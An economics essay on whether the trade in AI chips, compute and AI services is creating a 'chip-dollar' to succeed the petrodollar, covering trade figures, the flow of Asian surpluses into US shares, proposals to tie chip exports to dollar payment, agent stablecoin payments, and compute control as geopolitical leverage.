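In November 2026 Deutsche Bank's currency strategist Mallika Sachdeva argued that a "chip-dollar" is quickly replacing the petrodollar. According to the bank's figures in FX168's *全球贸易迎来历史性转折* (2026), world chip exports totaled $1.61 trillion in the four quarters to March 2026, compared with $1.53 trillion for oil and gas. In the four quarters to June, chip exports totaled $1.60 trillion and oil and gas exports $1.47 trillion.

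The gap widened because oil and gas exports fell after the war with Iran cut oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz by 77%. Chip exports didn't grow between those two periods. The lead could also reverse. Chip exports passed crude oil exports in 2020 and 2021, but then a rising oil price put oil back in front, according to Volkmar Baur of Commerzbank, quoted in FXStreet's *USD*.

High prices also inflate the chip figures. *AI and the global economy*, by the BIS economists Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), finds that exports of goods with high AI content have grown fastest, but that much of the increase comes from higher prices. Demand from AI companies has grown far faster than investment by chipmakers. If new factories ease the shortage, the dollar value of the trade could fall even as more chips are sold. Export totals also count some chips more than once, for instance when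 a chip leaves Taiwan for packaging in Malaysia and is then exported again.

Even so, the trade is large and mostly in dollars. The newsletter bepresearch reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, sets its prices only in dollars, and that the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix also sells in dollars. It says the same of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, but ASML's annual reports give the euro as its main sales currency. ASML is one of the most important allied suppliers, and its use of the euro shows that allied suppliers don't have to sell in dollars.

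Growth in the chip trade would raise the dollar's share of world trade only slightly. If world goods exports are about $25 trillion and 54% of them are invoiced in dollars, another $1.6 trillion of chips, all priced in dollars, would raise that share to about 57%.

### Who earns the money

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips and mostly Asian companies make them. As a result, Asia runs the trade surplus, while Sachdeva estimates that 70% of the industry's profits go to American firms.

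Suppose a cloud company in Frankfurt pays Nvidia $30,000 for a chip. Nvidia paid $8,000 to have the chip made in Taiwan, including memory and packaging. The chip travels from Taiwan to Germany without entering the United States. The Asian manufacturers earn the $8,000, and Nvidia keeps the other $22,000, most of it as profit.

The manufacturers' share is still large enough to matter. *Forget petrodollars, 'chip-dollars' show U.S. power now flows from tech dominance* (Ma, 2026) reports Sachdeva's calculation that Asia's surplus in the chip trade, excluding China, now matches the Persian Gulf's surplus in oil and gas. Aldasoro and colleagues find that Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have all gained from export prices rising faster than import prices. The gains are concentrated, with five firms bringing in 43% of Korea's export earnings in early 2026, up from 27% two years before.

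AI services work differently, because the seller is usually American. A bank in Brazil that pays an American developer $1 million a year for access to a model must first get the dollars by exporting something, selling an asset or borrowing. The payment then becomes American income, so no foreigner is left with dollars to invest. Arab News' *The real question about the world's AI future* argues that today's share prices imply trillions of dollars in recurring payments to a handful of American firms. If nothing else changed, payments on that scale would shrink the American trade deficit, one of the main ways the rest of the world gets dollars to save.

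| Step | Oil after 1974 | Chips | AI models and cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced in dollars | Yes, mostly | Yes, mostly | Often, but many sellers also accept local currencies |
| Foreign surplus | Large, in the Gulf | Large, in Taiwan, South Korea and a few others | Small, because American firms earn most of the revenue |
| Surplus invested in the United States | Treasuries and bank deposits | Mainly shares | Little surplus to invest |

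### From Treasuries to shares

The Gulf states bought government debt, but Asia's chip exporters and their citizens mostly buy shares. Ma reports that foreigners now buy more than twice as much in American shares as in Treasuries. South Korean households have 90% of their equity exposure in the United States, though that figure presumably covers only their foreign shares. According to Miao's data, official investors also moved into American shares in the year to April 2026, while selling long-term Treasuries.

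This money supports the dollar without doing much for the American government's borrowing costs. According to FX168, Jim Reid, Deutsche Bank's head of thematic research, told clients to expect stronger growth and more investment booms, but also more volatile markets and lasting rises in corporate and government bond yields. The switch away from Treasuries isn't complete, as Baur also counts Taiwan's Treasury holdings among the flows that now rival the Gulf's.

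Sachdeva thinks that a dollar supported by chips and shares is riskier than one supported by oil and Treasuries, partly because the money moves in a circle. American technology companies order chips, Asian manufacturers earn dollars, and savers in Asia use those dollars to buy shares in American technology companies. Higher share prices make it easier for the companies to raise money for more chips. But if customers don't buy enough compute to pay for the data centres, profits fall, the companies order fewer chips, Asia's surpluses shrink, and less money is available to buy the shares.

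When the oil price fell, Saudi Arabia earned less, but its Treasuries kept their value and it could sell some to cover the shortfall. By contrast, a Korean saver whose job depends on memory chips and whose savings are in Nvidia shares can lose both at once if demand for chips falls.

Shares also rise and fall in price much more than government bonds. Sachdeva estimates that American shares are three times as volatile as Treasuries, and technology shares up to ten times as volatile. If a portfolio of Treasuries typically gained or lost 5% in a year, a portfolio of American shares would gain or lose about 15%, and one of technology shares as much as 50%.

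### Would an AI bust hurt the dollar?

An early test came in the autumn of 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that chip shares fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first consecutive monthly falls of that size since 2008. An index of semiconductor shares lost over 17% in the worst week, and Nvidia fell 46% in seven weeks before rising 31% in one day.

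The dollar fell at first. In mid-October investors sold dollars and bought Treasuries because they worried that data centre operators might not become profitable in time to pay their debts (Reuters, *Euro gets much-needed reprieve as AI wobbles rock the dollar*, 2026). The dollar lost only about 0.3% that week. It slipped again in early November, when the midterm elections raised fears of tighter regulation (Reuters, *Dollar slips as Democratic victory stokes AI jitters*, 2026).

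The pattern then changed as the selling spread to Asia and Europe and investors moved into dollar cash and Treasuries, according to 中财网's *AI抛售潮席卷全球市场 避险资金推升美元走强* (2026). On 19 November, in the week of the steepest falls, an index of the dollar against six other currencies reached its highest level since April 2025, according to Reuters' *Dollar steadies as traders take breather from AI wobbles* (2026). The dollar gained about 2.4% against the euro between mid-October and late November, moving from $1.12 to $1.10 per euro, while the shares that supposedly support it collapsed.

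Interest rates explain some of the difference. In October American yields were falling, which made dollars less attractive to hold. By late November inflation had made traders almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December. An AI bust that forced the Federal Reserve to cut rates sharply would probably weaken the dollar, while one that came with high inflation might not. A wave of defaults would also test the dollar more severely than two months of falling share prices did. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, AI firms raised $243 billion through bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, and owed another $200 billion to private lenders.

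The autumn's evidence supports Prasad's view that investors move into dollars even when the trouble starts in America. A bust could even increase the dollar's financial leverage at first, because foreign firms with dollar debts need dollars most when credit is scarce and would then find it hardest to survive being cut off. The leverage would weaken later if savers in Korea and Taiwan kept their next surplus elsewhere.

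### Long contracts for compute

Chenxu Fu and Xianguo Huang argue in Project Syndicate (2026) that companies are building a successor to the petrodollar without any government planning it. They expect companies to build AI into everyday operations until compute becomes a regular cost, like electricity. If American firms dominate the market and charge in dollars, businesses everywhere will need a steady supply of dollars. Fu and Huang expect dollar stablecoins to carry some of these payments, which would add to demand for the Treasuries that back them.

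Their main example is a 20-year data centre lease that the AI developer Anthropic signed with TeraWulf, an infrastructure company. Both companies are American and would have used dollars whatever the currency's standing abroad, so the lease creates no new foreign need for dollars. It does show that buyers of compute are willing to commit for decades.

A foreign customer's contract would matter more. Suppose a bank in Bangkok earns all its income in baht and agrees to rent compute for $10 million a year for five years. If the baht fell by 20%, the bank's bill in baht would rise by 25%. To protect itself, the bank could keep dollar savings, buy dollars in advance or lend to customers who repay in dollars. Each would tie it more closely to the dollar, much as dollar debts do to exporters in Gopinath and Stein's model. The bank would also find it harder to change currency under a five-year contract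 than with a monthly bill.

But the seller doesn't have to charge in dollars. Amazon and Microsoft already let many foreign customers pay for cloud services in local currency. If the Bangkok bank paid in baht, Microsoft would have to exchange the baht, and the bank would need no dollars. Fu and Huang concede that revenue from AI would not build up abroad as oil revenue did. They also advise Asian governments to build regional data centres and develop local-currency payments so that their firms can use AI without depending more on the dollar.

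Pricing in dollars also creates little demand for holding them, because a buyer can exchange its own currency shortly before each payment. If buyers hold the dollars for an average of three days, a yearly trade of $1.6 trillion needs balances of only about $13 billion. At 30 days it needs about $130 billion, still under 2% of the $7.5 trillion in dollars that central banks hold as reserves.

*The Monetary Order in the Age of AI* (Agarwala, 2026) gives a more theoretical version of the argument, describing a "compute-dollar" circuit in which paying for AI infrastructure in dollars reinforces the ranking of currencies. Agarwala thinks countries can keep monetary independence only by pooling AI capacity and linking their digital currencies. Like Fu and Huang's argument, Agarwala's assumes that foreign users will keep paying American firms in dollars.

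### Making dollars a condition of the chips

In *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance*, Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes tying chip export licences to dollar payment. A country that wanted leading American chips would have to promise to settle its AI-enabled exports to other countries in dollars or dollar stablecoins. The agreements Washington made with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2025 contain no such promise.

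Girishankar reasons that the chips matter less than what their owners use them to sell. A country might spend $10 billion once on data centres and then earn $50–100 billion a year from exports that use them. That ratio looks far too high for AI services alone. Applied to the $650 billion that five American technology companies planned to invest in 2026, it would imply yearly revenue of $3–6 trillion. By bepresearch's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $39 billion a year in early 2026, though their revenue has grown fast. Girishankar's export figure is larger because it also counts physical products that contain AI, such as self-driving vehicles.

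That wide definition makes the rule hard to check. Take a company in Abu Dhabi whose model reads X-rays for a hospital in Berlin. An American inspector would have to find out four things:

- whether American chips did the work, when the company may also rent chips in other countries;
- how much of the price counts as AI, if the hospital bought a scanner with the software inside;
- which company received the money, since a subsidiary in Singapore could send the bill;
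- which currency the hospital paid in.

The company could easily show its dollar invoices and bank statements, but payments it hasn't declared would be hard to find. Girishankar admits that ordinary tracking would fail and proposes stablecoins instead, because they leave a record of every transfer. But a stablecoin's ledger shows only the payments made with that stablecoin, so it wouldn't show a second invoice that the hospital paid in renminbi through a Chinese bank.

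Inspectors could roughly estimate the data centre's sales from its chips. Suppose it has 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which rented for about $2.35 an hour each in March 2026. If they are busy 80% of the time, they should bring in about $165 million a year. If the company declares only $100 million of sales, the inspectors have a reason to ask about the rest. The missing $65 million might be hidden sales in another currency, but it might equally be idle machines, discounts for friends or the company's own research. The check would be better at catching large-scale cheating than at catching a few renminbi contracts.

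A dishonest seller could also obey the letter of the rule by taking payment in dollars and having a bank in Shanghai swap them for renminbi the same afternoon. The trade would count as dollar trade even though neither side held dollars for longer than an hour.

### Why a buyer might refuse

Dollar payment would cost the Gulf states little, because the Saudi riyal and the Emirati dirham are pegged to the dollar. Many of their exporters would choose dollars anyway. So the condition would have the least effect on the buyers most likely to accept it. An Indian or European developer has more reason to object, because its costs are in rupees or euros and its customers may want to pay in those currencies.

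Exposure to American law would bother many buyers more than the cost of exchanging currency. If every sale passes through dollar accounts, Washington can block a developer's customers one by one. Girishankar points out that China offers its chips and models together with payment systems outside the dollar. A government that distrusts Washington might accept worse chips in exchange for fewer conditions.

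Requiring payment in dollars also uses up bargaining power. Suppose American chips are worth $10 billion a year more to a Gulf developer than the best alternative. In Clayton and colleagues' model, Washington can ask for concessions that cost the developer up to that much in total. If a ban on serving Chinese customers costs $6 billion and dollar payment costs $1 billion, $3 billion is left for everything else, including any inspections that an AI agreement might require. If the inspections would cost $3.5 billion, Washington could get them alongside the ban, but not if it also required dollar payment.

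### Can a token be a barrel?

In CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar*, Benjamin Jensen proposes a broader plan. The United States and its allies would build data centres and power plants abroad and make the dollar the standard currency for pricing and clearing tokens, the units by which developers usually charge for AI. Firms could trade token futures, contracts that set a price today for tokens delivered later. An airline that expects to spend $5 million on AI next year could then lock in its costs, as it does with jet fuel. The contracts would be settled in dollar stablecoins, and officials would prepare the plan in private talks with companies and foreign governments.

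Oil suits futures trading because one barrel of a given grade is much like another, but tokens vary far more. Nvidia has presented a price range from nothing to $150 per million tokens, depending on the quality of the service, and different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Jensen recognises the problem and asks for a measure based on verified work instead of raw output, but nobody has agreed on one.

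Token prices also fall fast. According to bepresearch, the price of a million tokens of roughly GPT-4's quality fell from $36 in March 2023 to $0.60 in July 2024, or about 23% a month. At that rate, use would have to grow by 29% a month to keep the dollar value of the trade constant.

So far, growth in use has at least offset falling token prices. Anthropic's annual revenue rose about 14-fold in the 14 months to early 2026 while prices fell, and the rent for an H100 rose by nearly 40% in five months. The dollar trade may therefore be large even if tokens are cheap, but their falling price makes them a poor unit for long contracts. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) still proposes futures on tokens. The Chicago exchange group CME and its rival Nodal instead plan futures based on the price of renting chips, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), with CME's unit equal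 to one H100 running for an hour.

Futures like these could give compute a dollar benchmark, as the oil markets did for crude. China is developing its own standard. The Chinese company DataCanvas already bills customers in a unit it calls "one degree of compute". A benchmark in each country would fit a divided market better than a single world price in dollars.

### Models that need no American seller

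Users of open-weight models can avoid paying an American developer. Anyone can download and run these models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese, are leading examples. By late November 2026, according to a headline on the Chinese finance site JRJ, Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones every week for 30 weeks. Such counts often come from services that resell many models and miss much of what large companies buy directly.

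A German insurer that uses an American model through the developer's own service might pay $1 million a year to the United States. If it instead runs Qwen on servers rented from a German company, it might pay the equivalent of $300,000 in euros. The German company probably bought American chips with dollars. If a third of the rent covers those chips, about $100,000 of the insurer's spending still ends up in the dollar trade, $900,000 less than with the American model. If the chips were Chinese, almost none would.

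Open-weight models don't always reduce the use of dollars. An American company that switches to Qwen still pays for its servers in dollars, and a foreign company may run a Chinese model on an American cloud. Dollar use falls most when the model, chips and servers all come from outside the American supply chain, which is still hard to arrange on a large scale. bepresearch estimates that Huawei's supply chain can get enough domestic high-bandwidth memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 AI chips a year. The hardware trade therefore supports the dollar more reliably than payments for models do.

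### How much leverage would the trade add?

More dollar trade raises financial leverage only if it gives a target more to lose. The Istanbul bank would already give in if it faced more than a 1% chance of losing its dollar accounts. If AI trade added a tenth to its profits from dollar business, that threshold would fall to about 0.9%, making the bank only slightly easier to threaten.

Where the dollars go also limits the effect. Through the chip trade, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan earn and save more dollars, but they are American allies and unlikely targets of a financial cut-off. They matter for what they could withhold from others, which depends on who controls the chips, whatever currency buyers use.

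When an American firm sells an AI service, payment in dollars gives Washington little extra leverage, because it can already order the firm to stop serving the customer. The currency matters more when neither side is American. If a data centre in Malaysia rents out Chinese chips and charges in dollars, the payment probably passes through New York, where banks can block it. But both sides can foresee this, and a customer with something to hide would ask to pay in renminbi, so dollar pricing that persists out of habit gives leverage over people who haven't yet thought about avoiding it.

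Borrowing in dollars could have a stronger effect than pricing tokens in dollars, because it would give lenders in New York a hold over the projects they finance. Aldasoro and colleagues find that countries building digital infrastructure often have to import expensive equipment, and that its rising price has worsened their terms of trade. In the 1970s, Western banks lent petrodollars to developing countries, many of which ended up with large dollar debts. If governments and firms now borrow dollars for data centres, they will need dollars to repay the loans for years after the chips arrive, even if they run Chinese models and charge their customers in local currency.

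## Could AI make it easier to do without the dollar?

AI could make it cheaper to avoid the dollar, but using the dollar would still cost most firms less. Exchanging two minor currencies directly is expensive mainly because few people want to trade them, and better software can't fix that. Those who fear US sanctions may accept some extra cost to avoid the dollar. The AI systems that already make small payments on their own mostly pay in digital dollars.

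### Why baht become dollars before they become reais

Suppose a textile mill in Bangkok has baht and owes $1 million worth of Brazilian reais for cotton. A dealer who sells the mill reais for baht must hold the baht until another customer wants them, and the exchange rate may move before then. Few people trade baht for reais, so the wait could take hours, and the dealer charges more than in the busy market between baht and dollars, where another customer arrives almost at once.

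*Multi-Currency AMMs for Decentralized FOREX Markets* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost per dollar traded as σ × √(Δ / *Q*), where σ is the volatility of the exchange rate, Δ the size of the trade and *Q* the market's trading volume. At the same volatility, the same trade therefore costs ten times as much in a market with a hundredth of the volume.

Say that converting $1 million costs $500 in each dollar market, so the route from baht to dollars to reais costs $1,000. If the direct exchange rate is equally volatile, the formula gives these results:

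| Volume of the direct market, compared with each dollar market | Cost of direct conversion | Cost through the dollar | Saving needed to make direct conversion as cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $1,000 | $1,000 | none |
| 1/25 | $2,500 | $1,000 | 60% |
| 1/100 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 80% |
| 1/400 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 90% |

Converting baht directly into reais is cheaper than going through the dollar only if the baht-real market has more than a quarter of the volume of each currency's market with the dollar. If the two currencies move independently against the dollar, the rate between them is more volatile than either dollar rate, and the direct market needs more than half the volume.

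The savings in the last column also assume that software cuts costs only in the direct market, but the same software would work in the dollar markets too. If it halved every cost in the bottom row, direct conversion would cost $5,000 and the dollar route $500. The mill would still use dollars, but the extra cost of avoiding them would fall from $9,000 to $4,500. A mill willing to pay $5,000 to keep the deal away from New York would then switch. AI could therefore help people with a political reason to avoid the dollar long before it changes anyone else's habits.

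An earlier wave of automation did little to weaken the dollar's role in currency trading. Somogyi (2022), in *Dollar Dominance in FX Trading*, notes that traders already execute over 80% of currency trades electronically and that finding a partner takes almost no effort compared with trading by telephone. Yet at least 85% of trades still have the dollar on one side. Somogyi looked at 15 groups made up of the dollar and two other currencies, and the dollar dominated trading in 12 of them. The other three groups combined the dollar and the euro with the Danish, Norwegian or Swedish currency, and those countries trade heavily with the euro area.

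Much dollar trading would remain even if direct conversion between other currencies became cheap everywhere. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 13% of dollar trading comes from people using the dollar to convert one currency into another. Somogyi estimates up to 40% in the busiest dollar markets, based on how much trading drops when a third country has a public holiday. If all of those trades became direct, the dollar's share of currency trades would fall from 89% to about 82% on the lower estimate and 65% on the higher one.

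### What software can and can't supply

Software can work out a fair price for baht in reais from each currency's dollar price, and it can guess when the next customer will come. It might also match the mill with a Brazilian firm that needs baht that day. But if Thai firms want $5 million of reais and Brazilian firms want only $1 million of baht, someone else has to supply the other $4 million of reais and take baht in return.

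Automated pools replace the dealer with a program that holds several currencies and sets prices by formula. Investors supply the currencies and earn fees, but they lose money when the exchange rates between those currencies move, so pools work best for currencies that move together. Li and colleagues simulated the best arrangement they could find for 43 currencies, using trade in goods to estimate demand. In the simulation, the pools cut costs by 13% between 2008 and 2023. Only 18 of the currencies ended up in shared pools, and every pool included the dollar. The Thai baht shared one with the South Korean won and the Singapore dollar. The Brazilian real wasn't in any pool, so the mill's payment would still have gone through the dollar.

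A bank that avoids the dollar also has to keep cash in many currencies. Suppose it needs a $10 million cushion in each of 20 currencies, or $200 million in all. If shortages in different currencies are unrelated, a single cushion of about $45 million in dollars gives similar protection. Software that halved the bank's forecasting errors would reduce these sums to $100 million and $22 million. Avoiding the dollar would still tie up an extra $78 million, down from $155 million.

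In the IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) cite BIS research in which generative AI kept cash buffers and put urgent payments first without special training. The bank Citi and the payment company Ant International have tried an AI tool to reduce the cost of protecting against exchange-rate changes. Davidovic and Tourpe describe the use of AI agents in payments as early and limited.

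AI may help most with compliance, because much of the cost comes from gathering information. Before a bank in Bangkok opens an account for a bank in São Paulo, it has to find out who owns the São Paulo bank, who its customers are and whether any of them are under sanctions. If these checks cost $100,000 a year and the account earns $60,000, the banks will use their existing accounts in New York instead. Software that cut the cost to $30,000 would make the direct account worthwhile.

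The Bangkok bank can't learn from checks whether a Brazilian court would enforce its claim or whether the government will let it take its money out. Davidovic and Tourpe also want fixed rules to control how payments are approved and settled, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Cheaper screening would help banks obey American sanctions as well as avoid them.

Another obstacle is that most currencies have no safe asset to match Treasuries. In 2023 Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks from oil sales and struggled to use them. Better software would have made those payments cheaper, but it would not have given Russia more to buy with its rupees.

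Cheaper payments could strengthen the dollar. In September 2026, drawing on a paper for the Jackson Hole conference, Prasad argued that people who can invest abroad more easily will often choose American markets because they are the deepest. Prasad thinks the dollar's dominance will most likely become more entrenched if current trends continue, but that bad American policy could instead produce a fragmented system with no widely trusted currency.

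### Agents that pay in digital dollars

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, and some agents now buy what they need along the way. In a Project Syndicate article also published by AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, Fu and Huang expect this to increase use of the dollar. Agents need money that software can send at any hour without a person's approval. Dollar stablecoins already offer that across borders, and payment systems tend to favour whichever form of money gains users early. Stablecoin issuers then put the money they receive into Treasuries.

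Fu and Huang accept that central bank digital currencies could do the same job, but think dollar stablecoins may do so first. They point to Open USD, a planned stablecoin backed by more than 140 firms. The local-currency payments they recommend for Asia would also let regulators continue to see agents' transactions.

The best-known system for such payments is x402, which the American exchange Coinbase released in 2025. A purchase works like this:

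1. An agent asks a server for some market data.
2. The server replies with a price, say $0.03, and an address for the payment.
3. The agent's digital wallet signs a transfer of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and an intermediary records it on a blockchain.
4. The server sends the data.

The card fee on a $0.03 payment could be more than the payment, while a transfer on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, costs less than a cent, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). But agents don't strictly need stablecoins. In PYMNTS's *‘Crypto Dad’ Giancarlo Sees a Digital Dollar Built for Machines, Not Humans*, the interviewer raises the objection that a machine can't tell a stablecoin from a debit card. An agent's owner could also prepay a supplier by card, with $100 or the equivalent in any other currency, and let the agent spend the balance a few cents at a time.

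### How much agents spend

AI agents make many payments, but the total value is small. The research firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on the Base blockchain, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. FintecDaily puts the total value of agent payments across all blockchains at just over $50 million up to September 2026, which is less than the world's currency markets trade every second.

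Even this total is mostly not independent demand. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million, and traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went afterwards. About 21% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Some of those groups may be ordinary companies moving money internally, but their payments don't show that outsiders are buying anything.

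Ling and colleagues conclude that real demand was worth between $187,861, the amount that reached services they could name, and $20.3 million. Intermediaries paid only about $356,000 in blockchain fees for all 136.7 million payments, so inflating the count is cheap. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) used a narrower list of intermediary addresses and found 11.64 million payments worth $639,049.

AI agents' stablecoin payments have had a negligible effect on demand for Treasuries so far. If agents spent $44.1 million in 280 days and always kept a month's spending in their wallets, they would hold about $4.7 million in stablecoins. *Stablecoins After GENIUS* (Liang and Neiman, 2026) finds that the two largest issuers keep 79% of their assets in Treasuries or in loans secured by them. At that share, agents' holdings would put about $3.7 million into those assets. All dollar stablecoins come to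 about $270 billion, and forecasts for the coming years range from $500 billion to $5 trillion. Agents would have to spend vastly more to account for much of that growth. Issuers also buy only short-term Treasuries, so they would add little demand for the long-term bonds that investors have become less keen to hold.

*AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that USDC settles 98.8% of agent payments. That figure is weak evidence of which currency agents will use in the long run. Developers chose USDC as the usual currency of x402, and Ling and colleagues count only USDC payments by definition. These counts also leave out payments by card or through domestic apps. Alipay, for instance, lets AI assistants pay in renminbi, and India has a voice assistant for payments in rupees.

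The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes bitcoin, put 9,072 financial scenarios to 36 AI models for *Which money do AI agents prefer?* (2026). The models chose bitcoin in 48.3% of cases, stablecoins in 33.2%, and ordinary currency or bank money in 8.9%. Results varied widely by developer, with Anthropic's models choosing bitcoin 68% of the time on average and OpenAI's 26%. The experiment is weak evidence about future payments because no real money was at stake and a company that deploys an agent can decide what the agent pays with. The gap between bitcoin's 48.3% here and USDC's 98.8% in practice suggests that developers' choices matter more than models' answers.

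### Can sanctions reach an agent's wallet?

Suppose a laboratory under US sanctions has an AI agent that rents computers from a Malaysian company and pays in USDC. The American issuer, Circle, can freeze the coins in the laboratory's wallet without any bank's help. But someone first has to discover that the wallet belongs to the laboratory, and software can open a new one in seconds. Liang and Neiman cite an estimate that people hold about two thirds of stablecoins in wallets they control themselves, with no exchange or bank to check who they are. Washington can also apply pressure when someone converts the coins to ringgit, but they may have changed hands several times by then, and it would need to trace them back to the laboratory.

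American law lets officials demand records from a foreign bank that has an account in New York, and close the account if the bank refuses. Liang and Neiman warn that there may be no natural equivalent to this power if stablecoins replace many of these accounts. More people could then use the dollar even as it gave the United States less leverage.

Much depends on rules that regulators were still writing in August 2026. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 law on stablecoins, requires issuers to have sanctions programmes. The Treasury has proposed that issuers also block forbidden transfers between other people's wallets, which the industry opposes. The largest stablecoin, Tether's USDT, makes up about $191 billion of the total, and its issuer is based outside the United States. Liang and Neiman suggest limiting transfers to registered wallets at regulated firms. That would restore much of American control,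 but people who want to escape American oversight would then have a reason to use another currency.

### Platforms with their own money

A large digital platform could get around thin currency markets by making conversion unnecessary. For example, an Indonesian designer could sell drawings to agents on a Chinese platform, earn digital yuan and spend them on computing time there, so nobody would have to find a buyer for rupiah.

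Brunnermeier, James and Landau (2021), in *The digitalisation of money*, call such a network a digital currency area. Its currency would spread among a platform's users wherever they live, whereas traditional currencies usually spread within a territory. Digital money may let people use one currency for saving and another for payments, which would increase competition between currencies. But Brunnermeier and colleagues also expect platforms to package payments with data services and make it harder to move money to rival platforms, which would have the opposite effect. Citizens of small countries with close digital ties to a larger neighbour might start using the neighbour's currency.

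AI could strengthen such a platform by giving users more to buy with its currency, or weaken it by letting agents compare prices on rival platforms and switch in moments. The designer will also eventually want to pay rent in rupiah or save for old age, and will then need traders and safe assets again. When Brunnermeier and colleagues wrote, Facebook was trying to launch its own currency, but it gave up in 2022 after regulators objected.

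China has more of what it would need, including large platforms, popular AI models and a central bank digital currency. Girishankar warns that it could bundle payments with its chips and models. One system it could use is mBridge, which links the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Roach notes in *Competitors to the Greenback Are Less Significant* that the BIS helped develop mBridge and handed it over to the other partners in 2024. China's central bank reported that mBridge had processed about $55 billion by late November 2025, around 95% of it in digital yuan.

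That is roughly a thousand times the value of all agent payments on blockchains, which suggests that governments are doing more than AI agents to build payment channels outside the dollar. The total doesn't show how much of the money paid for AI or other technology, so it is weak evidence that China is tying its digital currency to technology exports. The 95% also shows that Thailand and the Gulf states have hardly begun to use mBridge for their own currencies, and a mill in Bangkok that owes reais would need that kind of use.

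## Is control of compute replacing control of finance?

Control of compute is already a better tool than control of dollars for keeping a country from building advanced AI. A buyer who can pay without using dollars still needs someone to sell it chips, and companies in the United States and allied countries make nearly all the best ones. But being cut off from dollars would hurt most economies more than being cut off from compute, because few of them rely on AI for much of what they produce. If AI comes to do a large share of the world's work, that could change within years.

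### When compute would matter more than dollars

The British scholar Susan Strange argued in the 1980s that states draw lasting power from controlling security, production, finance and knowledge, because that control lets them set the terms on which others act. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) adds compute to the list and argues that the other four increasingly depend on it.

A more precise version compares what a target would lose by refusing a demand, as Clayton and colleagues do for finance. Let *a* be the share of a country's output that depends on AI, *m* the share of its compute that others can cut off, and *r* the share of the lost output that it could recover by returning to older methods or using other models. A cut-off would then reduce the country's output by the fraction *a* × *m* × (1 − *r*).

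Suppose other countries can deny a country 90% of its compute, and it can make up half of the lost output. If AI supports 2% of output, the cut-off reduces output by 0.9%, and if AI supports 30%, by 13.5%. In the earlier example, losing 95% of foreign finance reduced national income by 3.3%, so losing compute would do more damage than losing finance once AI supported more than about 7% of output. The threshold is much lower for China, which would lose only about 0.1% of its income in a financial cut-off.

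The argument assumes that compute stays scarce, because otherwise a country that lost one supplier could rent from another. IFP, a Washington think tank, says that American cloud companies report shortages and that chipmakers can't quickly raise output. But supply is growing fast. The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new AI chips has doubled every nine months since 2024. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

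Suppliers must also be able to cut off access. A developer can close a customer's account in minutes, and a cloud company can stop renting machines to a customer within a day. A chip already in a foreign data centre is hard to take back, so an embargo on chips works slowly. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that gets no new chips keeps 40% of its former share after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

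Copied models are the weakest point in the argument. A thief who steals a model still needs chips to run it, and 1,000 chips can do only a thousandth of the work of a million. But much ordinary work doesn't need the newest model, and a free one running on a modest number of chips may be good enough. Models also get cheaper to reproduce. According to IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 in late 2024 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. Denying a country compute can therefore keep it behind the leaders, but probably can't keep it below a fixed level of ability for long.

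### The supply chain, stage by stage

An AI chip starts as a design, usually Nvidia's. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon with light, a step called lithography. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. TSMC does most of the advanced manufacturing in Taiwan. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor supply it with data fast enough to keep it running. The finished chips go into data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out.

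IAPS's 2025 estimates give Nvidia 80–95% of the AI chip market and TSMC about 90% of the most advanced chip manufacturing. Google's own chips may since have reduced Nvidia's share, but Google is also American and relies on TSMC. South Korea dominates the newer kinds of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Ereli, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold well over 60% of the wider cloud market.

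| Stage | Main suppliers | Who can block it | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, 80–95% of AI chips | United States | Huawei, Cambricon and others |
| Lithography | ASML, all EUV machines | Netherlands, and the United States through American parts | Older machines, with its own EUV unlikely before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced chips | Taiwan, and the United States through American tools | SMIC, with about half the transistor density |
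| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, with Micron of the United States behind them | South Korea and the United States | CXMT, which is only starting to make HBM in volume |
| Data centres | Five American companies, 71% of AI compute | United States, host governments and the owners | Its own centres, with about 10% of the compute supplied since 2022 |
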